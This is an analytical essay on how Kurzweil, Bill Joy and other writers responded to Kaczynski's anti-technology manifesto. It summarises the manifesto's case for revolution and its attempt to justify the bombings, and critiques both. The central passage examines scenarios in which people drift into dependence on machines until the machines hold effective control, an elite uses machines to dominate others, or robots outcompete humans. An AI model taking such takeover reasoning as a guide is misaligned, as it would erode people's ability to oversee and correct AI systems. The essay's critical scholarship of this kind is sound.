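# How Technologists and Philosophers Have Engaged with the Unabomber Manifesto

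## What the manifesto argued and how it came to be printed

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), by Theodore Kaczynski, better known as the Unabomber manifesto, argues against modern technology in about 35,000 words and 232 numbered paragraphs. Kaczynski, an American mathematician, was then an unidentified serial bomber who had killed three people and injured 23 since 1978. Two newspapers paid for the printing in September 1995 because he had threatened to kill again if they refused. Within five years, well-known technologists were quoting the manifesto at length, and some philosophers later assessed it as they would any other argument about technology.

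### The bombings and the bargain

Kaczynski (1942–2023) entered Harvard at 16 and became an assistant professor at Berkeley in 1967. He quit in 1969, built a cabin without electricity or plumbing near Lincoln, Montana, and in 1978 began sending bombs to people whose work enraged him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*. The FBI's name for him came from his early targets, universities and airlines. His bombs killed computer store owner Hugh Scrutton, advertising executive Thomas Mosser, and timber lobbyist Gilbert Murray. They injured others, including university secretary Janet Smith and Yale computer scientist David Gelernter, who lost the use of his right hand.

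In June 1995 the bomber wrote to The New York Times and The Washington Post. *Bomber Reveals His Complaints*, in The Spokesman-Review, reported that he offered to stop trying to kill people if one of the papers printed his manuscript in full within three months and then ran three annual follow-ups. If they refused, he would send another bomb "with intent to kill". The attorney general, Janet Reno, and the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, eventually recommended printing it for the sake of public safety. On 19 September the Post distributed the text as an eight-page section in all 850,000 copies of that day's paper, and the two papers split the cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*. Arthur Sulzberger, the Times's publisher, reasoned that if the killing continued anyway, they would have lost only the newsprint. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist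 who had followed the case, called the decision a gross mistake and predicted that it would not stop the bombings. No attack followed, but that doesn't settle who was right, because agents later found a live bomb in the bomber's cabin, ready to mail.

Kaczynski explains the killings in paragraph 96. He says that an unknown writer's essay would find no publisher, or few readers, or readers who soon forgot it, and so to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people". But in a 1971 journal entry, years before the first bomb, he wrote that he would act out of "personal revenge" and did not expect to accomplish anything by it. The political theorist Sean Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, points out that the same entry aims the revenge at the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for threatening freedom, and concludes that the motive was both personal and ideological. That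 seems right, and it makes paragraph 96 look like a justification he added later.

Publication led to Kaczynski's arrest. His brother David and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised the ideas and phrasing, and federal agents took Kaczynski from his cabin on 3 April 1996. His court-appointed lawyers wanted to argue insanity, but he wanted a political defence built on the manifesto. When the judge refused to let him change lawyers or represent himself, he pleaded guilty. He received four life sentences in May 1998 and died in prison in June 2023.

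### The argument in six steps

Kaczynski wrote as "we", in the name of a group called Freedom Club (FC), though he was its only member. About a fifth of the essay is about the psychology of what he calls leftism, which he treats largely as a symptom of the problems technology causes. His argument against technology does not depend on those pages, and it goes roughly like this.

1. People need what Kaczynski calls the power process: they must have goals, work for them, and reach at least some of them. Most people also need autonomy, in the sense that they (or a small group they belong to) direct the effort. A man who could have anything by wishing for it would have plenty of power, and would still end up bored and then depressed.

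2. Industrial society disrupts this process. Kaczynski sorts human drives into those that people can satisfy with almost no effort, those that take serious effort, and those that no effort will satisfy. The power process is the satisfying of the middle group. Finding food and shelter used to belong there, but now takes little more than obedience at a job. Security has moved the other way, because nobody can personally guard against a badly run nuclear plant or a distant executive's decision. People fill the gap with "surrogate activities", goals they adopt mainly to have something to work toward. Science is his leading example.

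3. No ideology is to blame for this. A technological society has to regulate behaviour closely in order to function, whether it is capitalist or socialist, and its decisions cover so many people that no individual counts. If a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it. Freedom, for Kaczynski, means control over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, alone or in a small group. So mild officials and generous constitutional rights don't restore it.

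4. Modern technology is a single system whose parts depend on one another, and people therefore can't throw out the bad parts and keep the good ones. This is the unified-system claim. His example is medicine, which relies on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a rich, technologically advanced economy to supply the equipment.

5. Reform fails. Each new device looks useful when taken singly, and the loss of freedom appears only in the sum. Cars were optional at first; then cities spread out around them, and most people no longer lived within walking distance of work. Once a society depends on a device it can't give it up, whereas the laws and customs that restrain technology sooner or later lapse. Reformers also face a dilemma. A small change fades as the long-term trend reasserts itself, and a change large enough to last would transform the whole society unpredictably,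 which reformers won't risk.

6. Only revolution is left. Its target is the economic and technological basis of society rather than governments, and Kaczynski says that it may or may not involve violence. Revolutionaries should increase social stress and spread an ideology hostile to technology, so that when the system weakens people will destroy the factories and burn the technical books. He admits that a sudden collapse would kill many people. His reply is that the collapse of a still larger system would be worse, and that to many people freedom and dignity matter more than a long life.

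Paragraphs 172 to 174 extend the fifth step to intelligent machines, to which people might hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted this passage in 1999.

The fourth step applies only to technology that depends on large organisations. In paragraph 208 Kaczynski gives the example of the refrigerator, which needs factory-made parts and a power supply. He separates this kind of technology, which forms a system, from small-scale technology that doesn't, such as a water wheel that a village craftsman can build. The dependence he describes is that of a product on the things needed to make it. Modern medicine needs chemistry, but it doesn't follow that a society with chemistry must make everything chemistry allows. He needs the fifth step for that stronger conclusion. There he argues that the temptation to use a powerful technology outlasts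 any rule against using it.

The fifth step in turn rests on five "principles of history", which Kaczynski himself describes as rules of thumb with exceptions. Near the end he grants that some of his statements "may be flatly false", yet paragraph 2 states without qualification that there is no way of reforming the system. The principles also pose a problem for his case for revolution, because if nobody can foresee the results of a large social change, nobody can foresee what would follow the fall of industry. Kaczynski accepts part of this and declines to design a new society. He still forecasts that people would live close to nature and that local autonomy would tend to increase, because without advanced technology people would have to farm, herd, fish or hunt.

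### Technology without a driver

Steps three to five rest on what philosophers of technology call autonomous technology, the idea that technical development follows its own logic and escapes deliberate human direction. This idea was well established before 1995. The French thinker Jacques Ellul had argued in *The Technological Society* (English translation 1964) that modern people transfer their sense of the sacred to "technique", his word for efficient methods of every kind. The American critic Lewis Mumford wrote in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970) that the demands of mechanical progress had acquired the force of a divine command. Kaczynski had read Ellul, though the manifesto doesn't name him.

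Kaczynski uses both a weaker and a stronger form of the idea. In the weaker form, nobody steers technology because its course is the sum of countless separate choices, most of them sensible. A parent sends a child for extra tutoring, a psychiatrist prescribes an antidepressant, and together such choices produce a society that no one chose. Accepting this requires no odd beliefs about machines, since economists and ecologists often describe unplanned outcomes. The stronger form appears in paragraph 119, where he says the system has "needs" of its own and human behaviour must change to fit them. He then needs to explain how a system without a mind can have needs. He comes closest in paragraph 143 and its note, where he describes a kind of selection in which less efficient societies lose out to more efficient ones. Such competition could push every society in the same direction without anyone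 intending it, but it is much harder to show that it leaves no room for choice.

### The first readers

The political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote about the manifesto in The New York Times in 1998, when the court was considering Kaczynski's mental state. He found the language "clear, precise and calm" and the argument careful, and wrote that if this was a madman's work, then Rousseau, Tom Paine and Karl Marx were scarcely more sane. According to Fleming, Wilson was arguing that Kaczynski was fit to represent himself, although people have often repeated the line as praise. Wilson was unlikely to defend the ideas, since paragraph 139 names him as one of the eminent social scientists who want people "socialized" more effectively. Kirkpatrick Sale, a neo-Luddite (a modern critic of technology who takes the name from the English machine-breakers of the 1810s), was less impressed by the prose.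 He called the manifesto "a woodenly written term paper" in a review that the Los Angeles Times quoted on the day of publication.

Michael Weinstein, a political theorist at Purdue University, went much further than Wilson. He at first ignored the manifesto because political theorists are taught to distrust ideas spread by force, and he read it only after a student and a colleague urged him to. In a newspaper essay he wrote after the arrest, while Kaczynski was still a suspect, he called it the most profound work of social theory he had read in the Clinton years. Its forecast impressed him. In his account, the machinery that keeps people alive had to fit the limits of the human body until the twentieth century, but it can now begin to produce better organisms to maintain it. Weinstein knew that science fiction and academic theory often described this prospect, and he credited the manifesto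 with treating it realistically.

Weinstein is less reliable on the parts about nature. He says that Kaczynski announces his own disbelief in the "nature" myth and recommends it purely to win support. Kaczynski does say he chose "wild nature" partly for its popular appeal, but he never rejects it, and in paragraph 5 he calls the destruction of wild nature highly important.

A third reader, T. Fulano (a pseudonym of David Watson), came from a radical movement that might have been expected to approve of the bomber. Fulano (1996) published *The Unabomber And The Future Of Industrial Society* in Fifth Estate, an anarchist paper from Detroit that had attacked industrial technology for years. "We need neither condemn nor condone him," he wrote. He supported this position partly by comparing the bomber to General Colin Powell, who had overseen far more deaths in the Gulf War and received medals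 for it. Fulano conceded that the comparison was inadequate, since two decades of mailing bombs is still the work of "one variety of maniac". He was less consistent about the victims, calling most of them little more than bystanders but describing the last two men killed as functionaries who had profited from ecological ruin.

Fulano was more critical of the text, whose idea of freedom he thought was Robinson Crusoe's, a lone survivor's independence with hardly any society. He objected that Kaczynski dismisses equality, help for the poor and kindness to animals as values that serve the industrial system, when several are far older than industry and anyone resisting the system would need them. He also pointed out that paragraph 96 undermines itself. If the flood of media makes readers forget whatever they read, killing people to gain readers achieves nothing, and the public remembers the killing.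 Fulano suspected "rationalization long after the fact" for grudge killings, and the 1971 journal entry partly supports that guess.

Fulano expected that a revolutionary campaign to destabilise society would drive frightened people closer to the state. He put his hopes instead in communities working openly together. Kaczynski had written that people would one day be so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. Fulano answered that people already depended on machines that much, and that Kaczynski was therefore recommending suicide.

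## Ray Kurzweil quotes the manifesto in 1999

Fulano had attacked the manifesto's passage on machines that people depend on too much to switch off. Three years later, Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast for such machines, reprinted that passage in full in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Viking, 1999). Kurzweil had founded companies that made music synthesizers, speech-recognition software and reading machines for blind people. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of a human brain by about 2020, and that by 2099 no clear line would separate people from computers. He based this on his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that technology speeds up because each advance helps to produce the next. He expected the results to be mostly good.

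Kurzweil quotes the manifesto at the end of a chapter about the state of computing in 1999. He opens the chapter by imagining that every computer stopped working. In 1960, he writes, few people would have noticed, but in 1999 the power would fail, most vehicles wouldn't run, and nobody could collect or cash a paycheck. People take comfort in being able to turn computers off, but he thinks it is closer to the truth that computers could shut us down. By the time he quotes Kaczynski on dependence, he has made part of the same argument himself.

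### The argument of the quoted passage

Kurzweil quotes paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto, about 600 words. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people, and he infers that "presumably" the machines would then do all the work. This inference needs more support than he gives it, since a machine that does a job better might still cost more than a person, and some people might still prefer a human nurse. He then says that either the machines would make all their own decisions without oversight or people would keep control of them.

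Suppose the machines decide for themselves. Kaczynski declines to guess what they would do and says only that humanity would be at their mercy. He expects neither a deliberate surrender by people nor a seizure of power by machines. What he expects is a drift into dependence, which goes like this:

1. Society's problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
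3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the machines so much that turning them off would amount to suicide.
5. The machines are therefore in effective control.

Kaczynski gives a reason only for step 2, and it is a good one because it doesn't require anybody to be foolish or coerced. Half of step 1 follows from the opening supposition, and the other half is an assumption. Step 3 is a guess, which he hedges with "may". He only asserts step 4 here, although he makes a similar point earlier with his example of cities that spread out around the car, and Kurzweil makes it again with his example of computers stopping.

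The inference to step 5 is the weakest. A patient who can't perform an operation can still choose the surgeon, refuse the surgery or complain about the result. Kaczynski assumes that people who can't make a decision well also can't set its aims, check how it turned out, or replace one machine with another. That might be true if the machines were far enough ahead, but he doesn't argue for it.

It's also not obvious why this outcome would be bad. Kaczynski himself says people hand over decisions because the results improve, and he gives no reason to think the improvement would stop. Losing control is a harm in itself under his definition of freedom, but a reader who doesn't share that definition needs a further premise, which Kaczynski leaves open, that the machines would at some point act against people's interests.

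Kaczynski thinks that if people keep control of the machines, an ordinary man might control his car or personal computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems, "just as it is today". He doesn't defend that description of the present. He says that better techniques would give the elite more control over everyone else than it has now, and that the masses would become a useless burden because the elite would no longer need their labour.

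In Kaczynski's scenario, the elite's temperament determines what happens next. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A "humane" one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the masses died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would meet people's physical needs, supervise their children's upbringing, supply hobbies, and give "treatment" to anyone who was dissatisfied.

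The masses become useless if machines do all the work and the elite values other people only for their labour. The second condition is a large assumption, and Kaczynski doesn't state it. He also treats the elite as a single agent, with no rival factions and no government that answers to voters. Earlier paragraphs of the manifesto support his claim about better techniques of control by discussing drugs, gene therapy and electrical stimulation of the brain, but the excerpt doesn't include that support.

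Kaczynski argues that life would be purposeless even under a benevolent elite. Someone would have to engineer people, biologically or psychologically, either to remove their need for the power process or to divert it into a harmless hobby. He says these people might be happy but wouldn't be free, and he compares them to domestic animals. This conclusion depends on the power process, which Kaczynski introduces in paragraph 33 of the manifesto and argues for at length. Kurzweil's readers see the term without a definition. Those who doubt that people have this need could see the same scenario as a comfortable life without work.

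### What the excerpt leaves out

Kurzweil quotes the three paragraphs in full, with only trivial differences in wording. But the passage begins with "First" because Kaczynski is starting a survey of possible futures. The survey assumes that industrial society survives the next several decades and gets rid of its bugs, a condition he sets in paragraph 171. He was not at all sure that this would happen. In the ten paragraphs before 171, he describes a system struggling to control human behaviour, expects the matter to be settled one way or the other in perhaps 40 to 100 years, and urges revolutionaries to help bring about a breakdown. Kurzweil's book presents the scenario without this context, so it looks more like a forecast than it did in the manifesto.

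Kaczynski next supposes, in paragraph 175, that artificial intelligence fails. Machines still take over the simpler tasks. A growing number of people can't reach the level of training employers demand, and those with jobs face more and more training, narrower tasks and stronger pressure to conform. In paragraph 176 he allows for mixtures of his scenarios. Machines might do the important work while people keep busy shining one another's shoes, driving taxis and waiting on tables, which he calls a "thoroughly contemptible" end for the human race. He can imagine no plausible future that is more palatable. His case against industrial society therefore doesn't depend on intelligent machines, though someone who had read only the excerpt would probably think it did.

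Paragraphs 177 and 178 bear even more directly on Kurzweil. Kaczynski predicts that within a few centuries neither human beings nor other important organisms will exist as we know them, because once people start modifying organisms they will have no reason to stop at any particular point. Either technology will adapt people to their new surroundings, or natural selection will do so slowly and painfully, and he thinks the first is much more likely. This is a hostile description of roughly what Kurzweil recommends. Kaczynski was thinking of genetic engineering and Kurzweil mainly of computers, but both expected technology to remake the species. If Kurzweil had also printed these two paragraphs, readers would have seen that he and Kaczynski disagreed much less about where technology was heading than about whether to welcome it.

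In paragraph 179, Kaczynski concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system". Kurzweil's quotation ends five paragraphs earlier, so his readers get the calm reasoning without the call to action it supports.

### The name after the passage

Kurzweil prints the passage under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", with no introduction, and puts Kaczynski's name after the last line. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, pointed out that readers of the printed book don't discover the author until they turn the page. Before then, they have little reason to suspect anything unusual. In 1995 the passage's "we" stood for a supposed revolutionary group, but here it looks like any author's "we".

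The late attribution may simply result from the book's layout, though it could be deliberate. Kurzweil opens many sections with quotations, including ones from Claude Debussy and Gregory Bateson earlier in the same chapter, and always puts the name last. Most are a few lines long, but this one is long enough to push the name onto the next page. He doesn't comment on the placement. Whatever he intended, readers form a view of the argument before they know who wrote it.

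Kurzweil doesn't mention Kaczynski again until the last paragraph of the section. There he gives the manifesto's title and popular name but says nothing about the bombs or the people they killed. The murders come up only in the dialogue that follows, when an invented character raises them.

### Luddites, jobs and merger

Kurzweil starts his reply with the original Luddites. In his telling, the weavers of Nottingham had lived modestly but comfortably from family businesses for hundreds of years, until the power loom and other machines ended their livelihoods and moved economic power to the machines' owners. The name came from Ned Ludd, a boy who, according to legend, broke two textile machines through clumsiness. People then blamed him whenever factory equipment was damaged. In 1812 the weavers formed a secret society and made threats and demands, and many factory owners complied. Bloody clashes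 followed later that year, and the movement dissolved after the government imprisoned and hanged its prominent members.

Kurzweil sympathizes with the weavers. Designing, making and selling the machines created new and better-paid jobs, but he grants that this was little comfort to the weavers, whom nobody retrained. He also recalls that the musicians' union objected when advertising agencies began using Kurzweil synthesizers in place of live musicians. His company replied that synthesizers also created work, because makers of industrial films who couldn't afford an orchestra could now pay one musician for original music. He admits that the company didn't persuade the union, since synthesizer players tended not to be members.

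He then turns to the long-run figures for the United States, which he thinks show clearly that automation creates more and better jobs than it destroys:

| | Earlier | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 12 million in 1870, about a third of the civilian population | 126 million in 1998, about two thirds |
| Output per person, constant dollars | $530 in 1870 | at least ten times as much |
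| Adults with a high-school diploma | 2 percent in 1870 | over 80 percent |
| College students | 52,000 in 1870 | 15 million |
| Share of the population in farm production | about a third around 1900 | about 3 percent |

He also notes that life expectancy in North America and northwestern Europe has doubled from about 37 years at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

These figures are a fair answer to the weavers' fear that machines would leave no work, but not to the quoted passage. Kaczynski supposes machines that do everything better than people, and the American economy had no such machines between 1870 and 1998. He concedes the gain in life expectancy in his first paragraph, but he objects to how people live during the extra years.

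Kurzweil sees the first of these problems. He says automation removes low-skill jobs and adds new high-skill ones, which is why spending on education keeps growing. But he expects the skills required to keep rising until they exceed the abilities of most people and eventually of everyone, at which point education will no longer help. He concludes that humans can keep pace only by merging with their technology.

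So Kurzweil accepts Kaczynski's starting point but rejects the division into two cases. If people become part machine, it is no longer clear that either side controls the other. Kaczynski's argument assumes that people and machines stay separate, which is a real gap. Merger might undo step 3 of the drift, because people with enhanced minds could perhaps follow the decisions that had become too complex for them. But it would make step 4 worse, since a person who thinks partly with a machine can't switch it off and carry on as before. It would also do little about the elite. In Kurzweil's forecast for 2099, people without neural implants can't take a meaningful part in conversation with those who have them, which leaves them about as powerless as Kaczynski's masses.

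Several of his nearer forecasts also resemble the scenarios he had just quoted. For 2009 he predicted an underclass whose skills had fallen far behind, and which public assistance and general affluence kept politically quiet, close to what Kaczynski expected from soft-hearted liberals. For 2019 he predicted that the law would still require a responsible human for every decision, but that people would make few decisions without relying heavily on machines. He describes that year's computers as outwardly subservient to "apparent human control". Kaczynski would have called this drift, but Kurzweil reports it without alarm, as an undercurrent of public concern.

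Kurzweil gives his verdict on the manifesto in one short paragraph. He predicts that Luddism will broaden from a worry about livelihoods into one about what human beings essentially are, but that it will fail again because it has no workable alternative. He finds the manifesto compelling on the dangers and damage of industrialisation, but finds Kaczynski's remedy, a return to nature, neither compelling nor feasible, because "there is too little nature left to return to" and there are too many people.

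Kurzweil is right about the number of people, but Kaczynski hadn't overlooked it. In paragraph 167 he says that the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced technology, and he accepts the deaths that would follow. Most readers will find those deaths a decisive objection to his proposal, but they don't show that he got the facts wrong. He has a stronger reply to the point about the shortage of nature. In paragraph 184 he writes that nature takes care of itself and that its scars would slowly heal once industry was gone. Kurzweil also overstates the proposal when he says the species would drop all its technology, since Kaczynski opposes the kind that depends on large organisations.

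### Molly's objections

Most chapters of the book end with a conversation between Kurzweil and a sceptical, funny imaginary reader, whom he eventually names Molly. Earlier, she proposes that people stop building superior machines, and he replies that they can't, because of the Law of Accelerating Returns. After "The New Luddite Challenge", they chat about computer-written poems and a painting program, and then she asks about Kaczynski.

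Molly begins with the argument itself, asking whether the human race is already dependent in the way Kaczynski described, given what would happen if all the computers stopped. Kurzweil answers that it is, but that the machines aren't yet intelligent enough. He therefore concedes step 4 of the drift for 1999, while the remaining steps depend on progress in computing, which he spends the book predicting.

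She says the quotation was surprisingly coherent. He agrees, citing Wilson's verdict on the prose, and mentions that Kaczynski has gained a following among opponents of technology on the internet, which they both find ironic. When she asks why he quoted Kaczynski at all, his first reason is that the manifesto describes the harms of the technological age, from psychological alienation to environmental injury, as persuasively as anything else does.

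Molly doubts that the Luddites want Kaczynski as their symbol, and tells Kurzweil that he is discrediting their movement by making Kaczynski its spokesman. Kurzweil calls the objection legitimate and gives a second reason for the quotation, which is that it is an example of violent Luddism. The original movement turned violent, and he thinks a violent reaction to intelligent machines is a strong possibility in the coming century. Molly isn't satisfied, since he seemed to be using the passage as more than an example of a fringe phenomenon. He then gives a third reason, that he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with.

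Only the third reason fits what Kurzweil did. If he had wanted an example of violent Luddism, he would have quoted a threat or the paragraph in which Kaczynski explains the killings, but the three paragraphs he chose contain no violence by Luddites. Molly's complaint about fairness still stands, though, and Kurzweil grants it without doing anything about it. Peaceful critics of technology such as Kirkpatrick Sale were easy to find in 1999, yet apart from Kaczynski, the notes to Kurzweil's section cite only a history of the handloom weavers, some Luddite websites and volumes of statistics.

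When she asks what he agreed with, Kurzweil quotes most of paragraph 121, which uses medicine as an example to argue that technology is a unified system. "So far, so good," he says. But he says "we part company" over Kaczynski's judgement that the bad parts of technology outweigh the good. He doesn't think this judgement is crazy. The risks are real, and humanity might come to regret its technological path, but he believes the potential gains are worth the risks. He adds that this is a belief he can't easily demonstrate.

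Kurzweil is unusually candid about where he and Kaczynski disagree, though Kaczynski didn't locate the disagreement in quite the same place. Kaczynski begins paragraph 121 by giving a reason why industrial society "cannot be reformed in favor of freedom", and Kurzweil's "so far, so good" covers that sentence too. Kurzweil then weighs benefits against risks. When Molly asks about the benefits, he lists wealth, longer life, better health and the one he cares about most, the expansion of the mind and of knowledge, which he calls a spiritual quest. He doesn't list freedom, which Kaczynski had ranked above a long life, and he never says why that ranking is wrong or how his future would protect freedom.

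Molly asks whether he would really risk the survival of the human race for a spiritual quest. "Yeah, basically," he replies, adding that it is the material gains that draw society along.

Molly is still uncomfortable because Kaczynski is a confessed murderer. Kurzweil says he is glad Kaczynski is behind bars and that his tactics deserve condemnation and punishment, but that terrorism survives because it is effective. Molly disagrees, saying that terrorism makes people dismiss the terrorist's ideas as crazy. Kurzweil answers that this is one reaction, but that a mind has more than one. Part of it reasons that evil and crazy acts must come from an evil and crazy thesis, while another part reasons that someone who goes to such extremes must feel very strongly, so there may be something in a more moderate version of his views. Kurzweil is describing how people react, and he doesn't claim that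 the second inference is sound. It isn't, because strong feeling is no evidence that a belief is true.

Molly thinks this sounds like Hitler's "big lie". Kurzweil sees a similarity but says that Hitler's views were as extreme as his tactics, whereas a modern terrorist's views may not be. He thinks many aspects of Kaczynski's argument are reasonable, even though it ends up in an extreme place. "Yeah, a primitive cabin in Montana," she says. Kurzweil repeats that there is no longer enough nature to go around, and she gets him to agree that technology is to blame, along with the population boom it made possible. He concludes that it is too late to go back.

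Kurzweil recommends that people not view the advance of technology as an impersonal, inexorable force. Molly reminds him that he has been calling it inexorable throughout the book. He admits that nobody is going to stop it but maintains that people can shape its direction, as he has tried to do in his own work.

This advice is hard to reconcile with his approval of paragraph 121. If people can't remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good, it isn't clear how they could shape it. He gave a more definite answer in 2004, in the American Foundation for the Blind's *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 3 of 4*. He said that the same laboratory and knowledge could produce a cure for cancer or a terrorist's virus, and that society should therefore spend tens of billions of dollars on defensive technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, had already told Joy that such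 developments were inevitable and needed ethical guidelines and oversight. His point about laboratories differs slightly from Kaczynski's, which was about what medicine needs in order to advance. But spending on defences is at least consistent with paragraph 121, because a society can add them without removing anything. It doesn't help with the drift into dependence, since a society that builds a new protective technology for each dangerous one will depend on more machines than before.

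## Bill Joy builds a warning on the same passage

Before his book came out, Kurzweil gave part of it to Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and it alarmed Joy. Joy had been the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and had helped develop the programming language Java, so nobody could easily take him for an enemy of computers. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired, a magazine known for its optimism about technology. He reprinted the three paragraphs of the manifesto that Kurzweil had quoted and proposed that humanity stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

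Joy dates his worry to autumn 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. He was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil said technology would improve faster and faster, and people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and hearing a strong case for them from an inventor he respected shook him. When he read the pages Kurzweil gave him, he felt sure Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

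Joy doesn't return to Searle's objection in the essay, and he was right to drop it. A machine doesn't have to be conscious to make decisions that people come to rely on, or to use up resources that people need.

### How Joy presents Kaczynski

Joy introduces the quotation only as a passage that troubled him in Kurzweil's book, and keeps Kurzweil's heading, "The New Luddite Challenge". Nothing in the main text at that point suggests that anyone but Kurzweil wrote it, so Wired's readers, like Kurzweil's, finished the passage before learning whose it was. But Joy names Kaczynski in the next sentence and immediately mentions the three deaths, the 17 years of bombing and the injuries to his friend David Gelernter. Joy says he felt that he could easily have been the next target. In Kurzweil's book, the killings come up only later, when an invented character mentions them.

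Joy calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane. He says that Kaczynski is clearly a Luddite but that calling him one doesn't refute his argument. He admits, with difficulty, that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

Joy's concession covers only three of the manifesto's 232 paragraphs, and it leaves out the revolution and nearly everything about the power process. He quotes nothing else from the manifesto, and he doesn't say which part of the reasoning has merit. The passage contains two scenarios, one about dependence on machines and one about an elite that controls them, and a reader could accept either without the other.

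Joy also describes handing friends Kurzweil's book, letting them read the quotation, and watching their reaction when they discovered who wrote it. This informal test could have shown whether Kaczynski's name changes what people think of the argument, but Joy never reports how anyone reacted. Even a clear result would have shown only that his friends found the passage plausible when they didn't know who wrote it.

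Journalists dropped the limits on Joy's concession before the magazine had gone on sale. In *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Joel Garreau (2000) wrote in The Washington Post that Joy found himself "essentially agreeing, to his horror," with a core argument of the Unabomber, that advanced technology threatens the human species. But the manifesto's core argument is about freedom, and Joy had stopped short of agreeing. In The New York Times the next day, John Markoff (2000) ended the quotation at "some merit in the reasoning", without "in this single passage". He also left out Joy's remark that Kaczynski was a Luddite, so "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument" seems to refer to the murders and the insanity instead of to that label. Joy may well have believed that these didn't dismiss the argument either, but he didn't write it. The publisher's note in Kaczynski's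 *Technological Slavery* later extended the concession to Kaczynski's writing in general.

The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski extract when Joy's real subject was the risk of future technology. That describes the essay fairly, but Joy had put the extract near the top and said he felt compelled to confront it. *Man and Machine*, an essay on risk and trust in artificial intelligence, was still quoting the extract in 2013. It takes Kaczynski's sentences about machine-made decisions from Joy's article and leaves out the part about the elite.

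### Moravec's robots and Hillis's calm

Joy treats Kaczynski's scenario as a case of unintended consequences. He compares it with how bacteria became resistant to overused antibiotics and mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. He argues that complex systems have many interacting parts, so any change spreads in ways that are hard to predict.

Joy's comparison with antibiotics and DDT doesn't fit very well. Those stopped working, whereas in the drift into dependence the machines work so well that people stop deciding things for themselves. Kaczynski's ruthless elite would also know exactly what it was doing. Joy reads an argument about technology that succeeds as one about technology that goes wrong, which is the subject of most of his essay.

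He found more support in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec begins with an episode from natural history. North and South America were once separate, and marsupials populated the southern continent. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined them, placental mammals from the north, with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expects superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market:

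1. Robotic industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space.
2. Their competition drives the prices of these things beyond human reach.
3. People can no longer afford the necessities of life, and die out.

Moravec allows humans some respite, because no real market is completely free. Governments could tax the robot industries and support people in luxury, perhaps for a long time. They could also pass laws requiring the robots to be "nice". In Joy's account, Moravec still expects robots to eventually replace us.

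Joy calls this material "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". It supports the conclusion that people could end up at the mercy of machines, but for a different reason. A critic in the libertarian magazine Reason noted that people become dependent on robots in the manifesto's scenario, whereas in Moravec's the robots outcompete them for resources. Kaczynski's scenario doesn't require such competition, so Moravec adds a reason the quoted passage lacks for thinking that rule by machines might be bad for people who don't share Kaczynski's idea of freedom.

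The two arguments would also be stronger if Joy connected them instead of only setting them side by side. Moravec's breathing room depends on governments that can still coerce robot industries. If Kaczynski is right about the drift into dependence on machines, governments will by then be relying on machines for their own decisions, and this protection might fail.

The comparison with marsupials is incomplete, however, because placental mammals never belonged to the marsupials, while robots start out as somebody's property. As long as they remain so, their earnings go to human owners. Some people might then starve while others grew very rich, which is closer to Kaczynski's elite than to the extinction of a species. Moravec's argument requires robot industries that act on their own behalf, and he takes them for granted in the passage Joy quotes.

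Joy next flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences he respected more than anyone's. Joy went through the passages that disturbed him. Hillis responded only to Kurzweil's scenario of people merging with robots. He thought it would happen gradually and that people would adapt. Joy wasn't totally surprised, because Kurzweil's book quotes Hillis as willing to take a silicon body if it would let him live to 200.

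Kaczynski's drift into dependence is also a gradual change that people get used to, and he thinks it is how they lose control. Hillis may be right about what people will feel, but their adjusting to a change doesn't show that it is good for them, or that they could reverse it if it weren't. Joy doesn't pursue this objection, and says only that Hillis seemed at peace with the risks while he himself was not.

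A similar calm is still common among people who build such systems, although it now sounds more like resignation. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her casually that he saw no alternative to permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he feared extinction more.

### Technologies that copy themselves

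While thinking about Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec, Joy remembered Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and takes revenge by releasing a contagious disease that kills selectively. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy writes. From here on, he mostly worries about what people like Kaczynski might do and no longer discusses Kaczynski's own worries.

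Joy's main argument concerns genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviates to GNR. He thinks they pose a danger that earlier technologies did not, because their products can copy themselves. When Casey Walker asked him to explain this in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, for the magazine Wild Duck Review, he used the example of flu. A factory has to make each bomb and somebody has to set it off, but a flu virus copies itself inside the people it infects, so a small act can do harm far out of proportion to its size.

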